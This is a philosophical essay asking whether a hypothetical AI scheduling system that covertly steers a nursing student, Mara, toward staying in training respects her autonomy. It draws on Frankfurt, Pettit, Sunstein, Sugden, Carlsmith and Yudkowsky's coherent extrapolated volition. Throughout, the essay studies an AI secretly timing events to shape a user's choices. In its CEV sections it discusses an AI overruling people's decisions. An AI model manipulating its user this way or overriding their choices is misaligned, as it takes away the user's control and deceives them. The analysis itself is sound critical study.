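### Frankfurt's intervener

Holding unused interventions against a system may seem odd. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. His argument used an example in which an intervener never acts.

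Frankfurt begins with threats. Jones has decided to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If he panics, forgets his decision and acts purely out of fear, he isn't responsible for the act. But suppose the threat would have been enough to make him act, yet he acts only on his original reasons. The threat then plays no part in explaining what he did, so Frankfurt thinks Jones is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him.

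Jones could arguably still have defied the threat and taken the penalty, so Frankfurt changes the case to remove that option. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not intervene unless he has to. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and steps in only if he sees that Jones will decide on something else. He would then use whatever means it took, such as a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thinks it would be unreasonable to excuse him, because everything happened just as it would have without Black. The demon who stood ready to keep Frank Zappa on the banjo has the same role as Black.

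The example doesn't depend on determinism. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch before he decides one way and never before he decides the other, so Black could use the twitch to predict his decision. Frankfurt also says that a machine programmed to do what Black does could replace him, and the system that overturns Mara's leanings closely resembles such a machine.

Some philosophers reply that Jones does have an alternative. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls this the "flicker of freedom" response. Black needs some early sign of what Jones is going to decide, and Jones could have given a different sign. Frankfurt accepts that it is in a way up to Jones whether he acts on his own or because of Black. Mara has the same kind of alternative, since the system's chance of overturning her leaning is 0.95 if she leans toward going and zero if she leans toward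 staying. This may matter for whether she deserves credit for staying, but it's little use to her if she wants to leave.

Frankfurt's case is good reason to separate responsibility from dependence. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) draws a similar distinction, between responsibility and control, but denies that this is enough to reconcile responsibility with determinism. Frankfurt would replace the old principle with a weaker one, that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it only because they could not have done otherwise. By this standard, Mara is responsible for staying if she was herself inclined to stay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, defenders of the old principle argue that it is unfair to blame people for what they could not avoid. But Mara's complaint against the system doesn't depend on whether she is responsible for staying.

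### Power that nobody uses

Frankfurt himself says of the case that what Jones does "is not up to him." This is a loss for Jones under the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, even though Black never acts. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the account to ancient Rome, where a slave counted as unfree however much latitude the master allowed, because the slave still needed the master's permission.

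Pettit says that someone interferes with a choice if they remove an option, replace it, misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. Controlling the agenda is a subtle way to remove an option, and manipulating how the person understands an option is one way to misrepresent it. Someone dominates a person's choice if they can interfere in it more or less at will, whether or not they do. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker speak freely at election time. The worker can speak only because the employer allows it. Freedom as non-domination means that nobody has such unchecked power over you, however well they would use it, so Mara's system would not make her free by being benevolent.

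A person can also be dominated without knowing it, and may discover only afterwards that they were not fully free. This gives the concept of domination a clear advantage when the power is hidden. Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, thinks the more basic wrong is subordination, or standing below another person in a hierarchy. On Pettit's description of Kolodny's account, subordination holds only between natural persons and requires at least one of them to register the inequality, and Mara and her calendar meet neither condition.

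Pettit requires the party with the power to know that they have it. It is debatable whether software can know this, but the company that sets its objective could, and Pettit accepts that a group can dominate someone.

Pettit thinks protection against domination needn't be complete, and that people have enough if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, at least in choices that matter for a flourishing life. His examples include managing one's own affairs and moving house, and Mara's decision involves both. He adds that social norms and the prospect of ostracism can sometimes keep the powerful in check without help from the law. These pressures might restrain a flatmate who could read Mara's messages, since the flatmate would have to face her if she found out, but they do much less to restrain a system whose influence she can't see.

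Other philosophers, such as Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, deny that unused power makes anyone unfree. As Moen describes their view, you are free to do something as long as nobody prevents you from doing it, so the employer's power threatens the worker's freedom but does not yet reduce it. One commenter on *Free to Optimize* described a man who secretly points a gun at a voter and rigs it to fire if she votes the wrong way. She happens to vote the right way, and someone later finds the machine. The commenter thought the man had presumably committed a serious crime even though nothing had happened to her. That seems right, but Steiner, Carter and Kramer could say that he is guilty because he put her life at risk, without saying that her vote was unfree.

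The disagreement matters less for a system that overturns 95% of Mara's leanings to go, because that system does prevent her from leaving most of the times she wants to. It matters more for a system that keeps to A but could switch to C whenever its operator liked. The outcome's dependence on Mara is 1.00 there, as it would be for the worker if the employer were going to tolerate whatever the worker said. Because the dependence test measures what a system would do, and Pettit objects to what it could do unchecked, a high score does not guarantee freedom in his sense.

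### Acting before the leaning forms

Arrangement C passes the dependence test because Mara would have gone if she had been inclined to go. The lunch and the tired evening come before she leans either way, and they make her inclined to stay. She then acts on that inclination without interference.

| System | Chance that she leans to stay | Share of leanings to go that it overturns | Dependence | Chance that she stays |
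|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to A | 0.55 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Overturns leanings to go | 0.55 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.9775 |
| Uses C | 0.97 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Shaping Mara's leaning keeps her in training almost as reliably as overturning it, and a system that does this gets a perfect score on the test. A developer who selected systems for high dependence scores could therefore end up favouring C.

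The test works better if we apply it earlier and ask how the outcome would have differed if Mara had begun the week with different inclinations. Suppose that if she had been more drawn to the other city, her chance of staying would have been 0.25 under A and 0.93 under C. Her initial inclination then changes her chance of staying by 0.30 under A but only 0.04 under C, so this version of the test does detect the steering.

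The test should vary what Mara wants or tries to do, as well as the system's model of her. If her old messages had been full of doubts about nursing, the system might have steered her out of training instead. The outcome would then have depended on her only as a prescription depends on a patient's blood test, because she would have supplied evidence for a decision that the system made.

The earlier test also flags harmless influences. Suppose the classmate mentions over lunch that the employer in the other city is about to go bankrupt. Mara would almost certainly stay however much she had been drawn to the job, so her initial inclination would make even less difference than it does under C. But the news would have helped her decide, and she would be glad to have heard it. Checking only whether her choice depends on her initial inclination can't distinguish a good reason from tiredness, because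 either can lead her to the same choice whatever that inclination was. To distinguish them, we have to ask which influences she would accept if she knew about them.

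## Testing whether the person would endorse the choice and how it came about

If Mara learned everything that led her to stay in training, she would probably be glad that somebody had told her about the other employer's bankruptcy. She would be less pleased that her system had sent the reminder on an evening when she was tired. Many philosophers have built theories of autonomy, or of what is good for a person, on reactions like these. They disagree about what the person has to approve of, which might be a desire, an outcome or the process behind it. They also disagree about which version of the person should approve. The second disagreement matters a great deal for C, because a system that can steer Mara's choice may also be able to steer what she later thinks of it.

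### Approving of one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves you to act. An unwilling addict takes the drug while wishing that a different desire moved him, whereas a willing addict approves of the craving. Frankfurt uses the term "wanton" for someone who doesn't care which desire moves them. On his account, people exercise free will by making sure that the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by.

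Mara seems to meet this standard under C. She wants to stay, she acts on that desire, and she doesn't want to be rid of it. Frankfurt adds that people can feel a lack of freedom when they realise that the match between their desires is not their own doing, and Mara might feel this if she learned about the timing. But she could also meet the standard under D, if the system altered her second-order desires along with the first-order ones.

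Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar theory, required procedural independence as well as a match. Approval is procedurally independent if nobody produced it by undermining the person's ability to reflect, as a hypnotist might. Mara's approval on the tired evening would then count for little, because the system chose that evening for its effect on her thinking, though her approval after a good night's sleep might count. But to apply Dworkin's condition, we have to know which influences undermine reflection and which improve it, and we turned to endorsement hoping to learn that.

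It is also unclear why second-order desires should take priority. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) imagines someone deciding whether to adopt a child. They now prefer a life of friends and volunteering, and they like having that preference. As a parent, they would prefer raising the child and would like having that preference instead. Their second-order desires would change along with their first-order ones, so they still have to decide which second-order desires to consult. Pettigrew also asks why, when the two levels conflict, a person should change the first-order desire rather than the second-order one, a question philosophers had already put to Frankfurt and Dworkin.

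Callard (2018) argues in *The Problem of Self-Creation* that people can endorse only what they already value. Suppose someone has three values and asks whether the first is worth having. If she judges by all three, she has already assumed that it is. If she asks what a person with only the other two would think, she learns what somebody else would endorse. She may conclude that she ought to value something new, but she does not value it yet. If Mara asks tonight whether she would like to become someone who loves the other city, she has to answer with values she formed without living there.

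### Advice from a better-informed self

Peter Railton's theory of a person's good relies on an adviser much like Mara's reflective self. On his theory, roughly, something is good for you if a fully informed and clear-thinking version of you would want you to want it in your actual situation. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. A better-informed Lonnie would know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

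C does well by this standard, since 87.6% of the time it gives Mara what her adviser would recommend. But Railton's theory is about her good, and she could get what is good for her without governing her own life. Under his theory, the adviser can also recommend how she decides. A better-informed Mara might want her to decide on a morning when she could think clearly, even at some risk of choosing wrongly. The system's score leaves out such wishes because it counts only which option she ends up with.

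Connie Rosati doubts that anyone could be a fully informed adviser of this kind. To compare two lives, the adviser would have to know what each is like to live. But years of nursing or of living in another city change what a person notices and cares about, so there may be no single point of view from which to judge both lives fairly. Rosati also asks why Mara should defer to an adviser who has become so unlike her. If Rosati is right, lowering the system's 90% confidence might not be enough, because there may be no fact about what Mara's reflective self favours.

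### Approving of how a desire developed

John Christman holds that, roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist the process by which it developed, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to that process. Their reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may prevent them from examining themselves. In later work, he asks whether the person would feel alienated from the desire if they thought about its history.

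To apply this to C, we would tell a rested Mara about the lunch and the reminder. She would probably accept the lunch, though perhaps with less pleasure once she knew why the system had booked it. She would probably object to the timing of the reminder. If so, her desire to stay is not fully autonomous, even if staying is right for her. Christman's account also gives the right answer about the bankrupt employer, because few people would object to having learned a relevant fact from a friend. The dependence test gives the same result for that news as for tiredness.

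However, the account relies on how the person reacts to the history, and steering can change that reaction too. After a year of lunches, with a weight of 0.82 on nursing, Mara might hear the whole story and not object. Christman could reply that the lunches had damaged her ability to examine herself. But she might reason as well as ever, using values the system had picked.

Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, avoids this difficulty because his account of alienation doesn't depend on whether the person feels alienated. He discusses adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to what they can get, like the fox who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach. Enoch argues that these preferences are less autonomous when injustice has helped to cause them. If secretly steering Mara for a year wrongs her, a similar argument would count against the autonomy of her new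 values, however comfortable she was with them. But we would need a reason to think the steering wronged her that doesn't depend on her approval.

### The case for steering her anyway

A defender of C can admit that Mara would dislike the timing and still ask what the system should have done instead. As with Petrov's breakfast, the system had to choose some arrangement. In every thousand cases like hers, C would give about 336 more people than A the option their reflective selves favour. Respect for autonomy would be hard to defend to those 336 people as a reason for letting them end up with the wrong career.

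Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, defend nudges in a similar way. A nudge steers people by the way it presents a choice, without taking options away, and they say it should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) applies this standard to different cases. It is easy to apply to Luke, who wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, and is glad when his doctor sends text messages. It also works for Ted, who wants to quit smoking and finally does because he can't bear the pictures on the packets.

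Thomas's case is harder. He is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. He has it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, and refuses if the doctor stresses what he could lose by going ahead. He is content either way. Sunstein accepts that the standard doesn't settle which advice the doctor should give, so somebody must look directly at Thomas's welfare or at what informed people usually choose. The standard still rules out nudges that people would dislike afterwards. But Sunstein admits that meeting the standard may not be very comforting if a nudge does so by changing what people want, and he quotes the end of *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother.

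Mara stays 55% of the time under A, so she is more like Thomas than Luke. The defence of C therefore depends on her having a real preference underneath her indecision. Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, objects to this kind of assumption. He thinks many behavioural economists picture a person as a rational agent with stable preferences inside a psychological shell that makes mistakes. The policymaker's job is then to work out what the inner agent wants. Sugden replies that nobody has explained how this agent reasons, or given an independent way to tell its preferences from the shell's mistakes. In his view, Thaler and Sunstein start from the claim that obesity is bad for people and infer that overweight people have made an error in reasoning about food, without identifying the error.

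Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, test the idea of such an agent with an imaginary man called SuperReasoner. He has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise like Joe, an ordinary man who is more likely to take the cream cake if the cafeteria displays it prominently. The display could influence SuperReasoner too. He knows all about cake and can resist it, but he may have no settled preference between cake and fruit for the display to distort, so removing someone's errors does not guarantee that a preference will remain.

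This creates a problem for the argument that some arrangement was unavoidable. As Infante and colleagues point out, that argument starts from the fact that people's choices depend on how options are presented, but then needs a standard for picking the best presentation that doesn't itself depend on presentation. The defender of C claims that a lunch and a reminder shift Mara's choice from 0.55 to 0.97 but leave her reflective preference unchanged. Both claims could be true, but the evidence that her choices shift easily is some reason to doubt that her deeper preferences are fixed.

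In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, a reply to Sunstein, Sugden (2017) adds that Thomas may not stay content. Shortly before the operation, he might read a medical website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. His judgement of what is good for him changes with the context, so we can't use it to decide which context he should choose in.

*The econ within or the econ above* proposes a way to defend underlying preferences without an inner agent, which is to understand them through structural rationality, or whether a person's attitudes fit together. Mara might, for example, have commitments to her family and to caring work that make sense only if she stays. This approach would help defend the idea of underlying preferences if her other attitudes clearly favored one career. But a person's attitudes can often fit together in more than one way, and for someone as undecided as Mara,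 either career might continue her life so far coherently.

### Result, method and consent

Even if Mara, on reflection, clearly favoured staying, her approval of the result would not be approval of the method, and neither would be consent. Thaler once removed a bowl of cashew nuts before dinner because his guests were spoiling their appetites, and they immediately thanked him. Sugden takes their thanks to show that they wanted the outcome. They also seem to have been happy with the method, which was in plain view, but Thaler had not asked for their consent first.

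| Case | Approves of the result? | Approves of the method? | Agreed to it first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaler's guests lose the nuts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mara stays under C and later learns about the timing | Probably | Probably not | No |
| Mara asks her system to hide job offers, then regrets staying | No | Perhaps | Yes |

Enoch explains why approval can't replace consent by separating two values that people call autonomy. *Nonalienation* means that your values or deep commitments determine what happens to you. *Sovereignty* means that you have the last word. They usually go together, but a government could, without asking you, impose a policy that fits your commitments perfectly. Someone who overrides your weakness of will may also bring your life closer to your commitments and still infringe your sovereignty. C may serve Mara's nonalienation, if the system is right about her, but it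 does little for her sovereignty. She technically has the last word, but the system has made it 97% likely that she will choose to stay.

Enoch doesn't think consent settles everything. A man who hands his wallet to a robber has not given the robber a right to it, and oppressed people sometimes consent to their oppression. If Mara ticked a box allowing her system to "optimise her schedule", she didn't really agree to C.

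In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if they were different with what they actually choose. He accepted that it can sometimes be justifiable to force people towards a goal they would pursue if they were more enlightened. But he rejected the further claim that, because a truer self inside them wills the goal, they aren't being forced at all. Anyone who believes this can ignore what people actually want and oppress them in the name of their real selves.

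C doesn't force Mara to do anything, and its defender can fairly argue that it is good for her and that the benefit justifies some loss of control. But Berlin's warning applies if the defender also says that she has lost no control, because her reflective self would have arranged things the same way. That claim would hide the loss we need to weigh against the benefit.

### When each path approves itself

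One could try to avoid speculating about Mara's reflective self by waiting a year and asking her. Suppose that after a year in training she would endorse staying with probability 0.95, and after a year in the job she would endorse leaving with probability 0.90. In the remaining cases she endorses the other option. If $p$ is the chance that she stays, the chance that she ends up endorsing whichever path she took is

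$$0.95p + 0.90(1-p) = 0.90 + 0.05p.$$

The chance that she ends up thinking staying was right is

$$0.95p + 0.10(1-p) = 0.10 + 0.85p.$$

The table compares A and C with a reversed version of C, which steers her out of training just as effectively.

| Arrangement | Chance that she stays | Chance that she later endorses her path | Chance that she later thinks staying was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.9275 | 0.5675 |
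| C | 0.97 | 0.9485 | 0.9245 |
| Reversed C | 0.03 | 0.9015 | 0.1255 |

A company that ran the reversed version could truthfully advertise that 90% of the people it steered were glad of how things had turned out, and a company that ran C could advertise a slightly higher figure. Mara's later approval of her path is always between 0.90 and 0.95, so it barely helps us choose between arrangements. Her opinion of staying, however, ranges from about 13% in favour to about 92%, because the system largely determines her verdict when it selects her path.

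The same problem affects the system's original estimate of a 0.90 probability that her reflective self favours staying. If her reflective self is Mara after a year in training, the estimate should be 0.95, and C scores 0.923 on the system's objective. If it is Mara after a year in the job, the estimate should be 0.10, and C scores 0.124, compared with 0.46 for A.

For such choices, Pettigrew himself proposes averaging the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves. We could similarly average the verdicts of the two future Maras. With equal weights, the chance that staying is right is 0.525, and C beats A by 0.5235 to 0.5025. But if the Mara in training gets less than about 47% of the weight, A beats C. Pettigrew recognises that somebody has to choose the weights, and we can't use Mara's later approval to choose them because the two Maras would disagree.

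Perhaps the two Maras share a deeper preference that one career satisfies better. Pettigrew considers a similar idea about someone who prefers rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety. They may have wanted physical pleasure all along, while their body changed. But he can't see what deeper preference would stay the same for someone deciding whether to adopt a child. Both Maras might say they want to be useful to others, for instance, but mean quite different things by it.

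Mara's case is not unusual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes experiences that teach people something they could not otherwise have known and change their core preferences. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that Sunstein's standard gives no definite answer about whether to choose such an experience, since people might be happy either way. They think measures of welfare might settle some cases, despite serious doubts about whether life with the experience can be compared to life without it.

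Later approval still has some value as evidence. If most people regretted an arrangement, that would be good evidence against it. Mara also learns things in a year of training, such as how she copes with night shifts and whether patients trust her, and an opinion that takes these into account is better for it. But the 0.95 reflects both what she has learned and what she has got used to, and we can't tell from it how much each contributes.

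### Carlsmith's three problems for idealised values

Giving Mara thousands of years to reflect instead of one, with unlimited information, would not necessarily help. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had long been inclined to accept that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value, but he came to think that this view faces problems of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a plan for a superintelligence to act on humanity's extrapolated wishes, similarly appeals to idealised people.

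The circularity arises when we ask which way of idealising a person is right. If it is whichever way they favour now, they can't be mistaken about it, and they may be torn between several. If it is the way they would favour once idealised, we have to know how to idealise them before we can find out. We could require only that the idealised person approve of the process that produced them, but Carlsmith thinks this is much too easy to satisfy. Somebody who brainwashed you into wanting only paperclips could also make you see the brainwashing as enlightenment. Mara's two careers both satisfy this requirement most of the time.

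The indeterminacy arises because equally good processes could lead a person to different values, depending, for example, on which books they read first. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who knew this in advance could call the novel brainwashing, but would call it insight after reading it. He also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light that he can't explain to the original Carlsmith. The original would rather have happy puppies, and it is hard to say whether the larger version has discovered something precious or gone wrong.

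Carlsmith allows that different processes might converge, or at least agree on a lot. Hardly any idealised version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks, so he can be fairly sure that would be a mistake. Such agreement would protect Mara from a system that steered her into a terrible choice. It is less likely to settle a choice between nursing and a decent job elsewhere, because sensible versions of her could favour either.

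The third problem, passivity, is that a person who always tries to match an idealised self never makes a choice of their own. Suppose you should do whatever you would do with full information, and one day you have full information. You would then do what you should, which is whatever you would do. To escape this loop, you have to choose without copying anyone. Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create themselves, and that their hypothetical selves are at most advisers. Even if every process agreed that his idealised self would be like Voldemort, he could reject that self and try to become someone else. He admits that he has not fully worked this out, and one might worry that a choice with no standard behind it is arbitrary. He expects that such choices can at least be distinguished from picking between identical options, because the person isn't indifferent.

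If Carlsmith is right, deciding about her career is one way Mara would have settled what she values. C makes that decision come out one way, so it does more than predict what her reflective self would favour and help her get it. Callard similarly describes acquiring new values as work that people do on themselves, guided by an imperfect grasp of the self they are trying to become. Parents, teachers and lovers typically help with this work rather than replace it. The classmate at lunch can help Mara in this way by telling her what nursing is like, whereas the tired evening makes her less likely to do the work at all.

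### Endorsement the system did not shape

The defender of C can reply that these difficulties count only against relying on the wrong person's approval. A system could instead use the judgement of a Mara it had not influenced. That judgement should at least be the same whichever arrangement the system uses. Her verdict after a year is a poor candidate, because the chance that she favours staying differs by $0.95 - 0.10 = 0.85$ depending on which path she took.

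The system could instead follow the record Mara made of her values in week 0, since it had no influence on what she wrote. But this would hold her to the values she happened to have then, much as George's assistant did with him in Ammann's example.

Sunstein suggests looking at what informed people choose, which would bring in outside evidence. If 80% of nursing students in Mara's position stayed after careful thought, with nobody steering them, the system would have some evidence about the decision, but not about whether Mara belongs with the other 20%. This evidence would also be harder to find if similar systems ran most people's calendars.

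One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested that a person could change in small steps, with each slightly improved version approving the next. This way, people avoid handing authority to a version of themselves they can't understand, and it is probably how sensible people already reflect. But the year of lunches also consists of small steps, and each week's Mara might happily approve the next. For this approach to work, she would also have to take the steps for her own reasons.

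The most promising process is a more ordinary one, in which Mara takes a free weekend, sleeps properly, and talks to people who finished their training and people who left, none of whom the system picked. She also knows which choice the system would steer her toward. Other things would still influence her, and she might reach a different answer on another weekend. But the system would not have selected those influences to produce her answer.

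The system could try to predict the result of this weekend and steer her towards it, but if it wrongly predicted that she would stay, C would make her almost certain to stay. If she actually has the weekend, she can decide for herself, and the system has nothing left to steer her towards.

Mara might still want help sticking to her decision. Pettigrew describes someone who installs an app that will log them out of social media after five minutes, because they know they won't want to stop once they start. Sugden mentions a British betting firm that let its 2.7 million online customers lock themselves out of their accounts. Customers locked about 3,000 accounts a week. If Mara decided to stay and asked her system to keep job offers away from her on tired evenings, the system would be steering her, since it would time the messages by their predicted effect on her choice. But she would have chosen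 the goal and agreed to the method, and she could change her mind about either on a morning when she was rested.

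## What coherent extrapolated volition permits

When Mara asks her system to keep job offers away from her on evenings when she is tired, she decides what help she gets. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV; Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a superintelligence that would help people without being asked. It would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and it would act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky intended CEV to keep humanity in charge of its own future. But CEV relies on predicting what people would choose, as C does, so we need to know whether it would protect Mara from C or recommend C.

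*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, says CEV is far too difficult a goal for anyone's first attempt at a very capable AI. It suggests CEV for a project's second AI, once the builders are confident they can give an AI a complicated goal.

### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond and asks you for box A, but you know the diamond is in box B. His *decision* is to take box A. Yudkowsky uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and thinks that handing over box A just because Fred asked would not really help him. He lists six other things you could do, without ranking them.

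| What you do | Does Fred get the diamond? | Does it steer his choice? | What his choice of box still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise him to ask for B | Yes, if he listens | Yes, if you speak up in order to change his request | Whether he gets the diamond |
| Open both boxes and let him look | Yes, if he changes his request | Yes, if you do it for that reason | Whether he gets the diamond |
| Hand him B | Yes | No, it overrides his choice | Nothing |
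| Destroy A with a flamethrower | Yes, if he takes B | Yes, by removing the alternative | Only whether he takes B or goes without |
| Secretly move the diamond into A | Yes | No | Which box he gets, but not whether it holds the diamond |
| Let him make his own mistake | No | Not this time, but perhaps next time | Whether he gets the diamond |

Every option on the list except letting Fred make his own mistake can satisfy his volition, at least regarding the diamond. Advice and open boxes may steer him, but they do so by correcting the belief that misled him. The flamethrower would get him to take B even if he still thought the diamond had been in A.

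Moving the diamond secretly doesn't steer Fred, because he would have asked for A anyway. But it fails the dependence test, because he gets the diamond whichever box he names. If he had asked for B, you would have left it there. This is the top-up policy with a diamond instead of a million dollars. Fred also comes away thinking he is good at guessing, which will hurt him when nobody is there to move the next diamond.

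Even letting Fred make a mistake can be a way of steering him. Yudkowsky includes this option because the mistake would teach Fred to choose more carefully in future. If you keep quiet because you predict this effect, you are letting him be disappointed in order to shape his later choices.

Yudkowsky gives four descriptions of what goes wrong if Fred gets box A. Fred would be disappointed. He would wish he had chosen B, whereas if he had chosen B he would be satisfied. He wanted the box with the diamond. And he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. These descriptions agree because the diamond is in B whatever Fred does.

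They don't all agree about Mara. In hindsight, she would probably favour whichever career she ended up in, and she can't simply look to see which one is right.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky also poses a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred's volition implies about the code of a superintelligence. Fred would need years of education to answer, and his answer might depend on how those years went. Fred as he is now might not recognise the person he would become. Still, some of his present wishes bear on the question, since he wouldn't want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips.

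Yudkowsky uses three measures to describe how far we can trust an extrapolated wish.

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is. Someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, either because of real randomness or because nobody can do the calculation.
- *Muddle* is how far the wish contradicts itself. Someone is muddled if they wouldn't want a banana once they had one, but would complain if they didn't get one.
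- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would readily agree. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument, after which the wish would seem obvious. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky's example of a medium distance is Fred's decision to kill Steve. Fred says he wants to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred. He also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. An extrapolated Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

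The distance to Mara's wish to stay is short if she would agree with the case for nursing once somebody explained it. The wish has some spread, because the system estimates a 10% chance that her reflective self would favour the job. The spread is larger if the answer depends on which life she lives first. If the two future Maras are given equal weight, the two answers are about equally likely.

Yudkowsky would allow only short-distance extrapolation between humans. If Fred says, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," that settles the matter. People are bad at extrapolating each other and too fond of interfering for someone's own good, although parents have to do some of it. C fails this test because Mara never hears the argument and so cannot disagree with it.

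But Yudkowsky doesn't hold a superintelligence to the same rule. He imagines a genie that warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, then grants it because Fred tells it to stop talking back. He sees little moral difference between killing Fred this way and shooting him. An AI that can predict a disaster may therefore have to overrule a decision that a friend would have to accept.

### When the AI would act

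Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". The last condition means the AI models how people would influence one another, since nobody forms their values alone. The AI acts only where these wishes converge, and it extrapolates and interprets them in the way people wish it to.

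Yudkowsky uses *coherence* to mean strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, with little muddle or spread and no strong opposition. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. He gives no formula, but if we multiplied the number of people by the strength of their preference, the 10% would have to care more than six times as much to win.

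The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. As distance and spread increase, the AI should reduce the weight it gives to "do this" more than the weight it gives to "stop".

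Where people's wishes diverge, the AI should leave options open and wait for them to decide. Arbital gives the example of an AI that stops people from being turned into paperclips but doesn't interfere with their pizza toppings. It also describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One sensible way to help would be to let them pick and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. Giving a vegetarian pepperoni because they would enjoy the taste most would be less helpful.

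Yudkowsky guesses that people would want CEV to provide "emergency first aid" to civilisation without deciding their futures for them. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, a young AI implementing CEV should leave the problem alone and call a programmer, or shut down.

He also expects CEV to turn gradually into direct voting. A person's present decision always counts for something in their volition, but a prediction that they will be horrified later can outweigh it. As people become wiser, their decisions and their volitions should come to agree, and then their votes can determine what happens without a separate rule for handing over control.

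However, people's decisions can come to agree with their volitions in two ways. People can learn more and choose better, or the AI can steer them towards what it predicts they would want. C makes Mara's choice match what her reflective self favours far more often than A does, but it does not make her any wiser. An AI that took agreement as evidence of maturity would have to exclude agreement it had produced itself.

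### Protections that depend on what people would want

The preference for "stop" and the rule about leaving options open both seem to count against C. But Yudkowsky revised the plan two days after his first version because he thought he had confused two purposes. One was to describe an *initial dynamic*, the procedure the AI starts with to find out what arrangement humanity wants. The other was to describe a "Nice Place to Live", an arrangement people might choose when asked. In the revision, he put his rules about coherence and influence in the second category.

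His reason was that a starting rule can be very hard to remove. If people have to compromise on every change, they also have to compromise on whether to drop that requirement. He allowed that the rules might still appear in the initial procedure if they didn't cause this problem. He also left out a proposal that the AI set a few background rules instead of managing the details of people's lives, although he expected people to like it.

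The revision weakens the protection these rules give Mara. The rules are mostly predictions about what extrapolated people would choose, and the AI would follow a different arrangement if those people would prefer it. CEV protects autonomy to the extent that people would want it protected after learning more and thinking longer.

Yudkowsky had good reason to expect that people's extrapolated volition would favour freedom. He wanted to avoid the outcome of *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots keep people safe but disregard their liberty, and he counted the wish for freedom among the wishes that CEV would consider. He later defended the desire not to be optimised from outside in *Free to Optimize*. If that desire is as common as he thought, the extrapolation should find it too.

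But the desire might not survive the extrapolation. If the desire evolved to protect people from selfish agents, as one of his commenters suggested, people who knew an AI was benevolent might give it up. Or they might keep it, as people keep valuing friendship after learning how it evolved. We would have to run the extrapolation to find out, and by then the AI might already be acting on the answer.

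### The libertarian's objection

Christian Rovner, whose questions Yudkowsky answers in the text, was uncomfortable with this. Yudkowsky had admitted that if humanity's extrapolated wishes split 80% to 20%, the majority might vote to disenfranchise the minority, and that nothing in CEV ruled this out. He had also said that if he later found he was one of a small minority of pure libertarians, and had given up his one chance to free humanity, that would still be better than being dead.

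Yudkowsky replied that Rovner believed in inalienable rights, which hold regardless of what anyone thinks, but that an AI could only learn about such rights from the people who believe in them. If most extrapolated people didn't share the belief, the majority might win. He asked whether a minority that believed in such a right should have power over people who didn't. Rovner wanted the minority's members to have power only over themselves. Yudkowsky said this would already impose a particular structure on everyone. When Rovner said that libertarianism is about not imposing your will on others, Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind.

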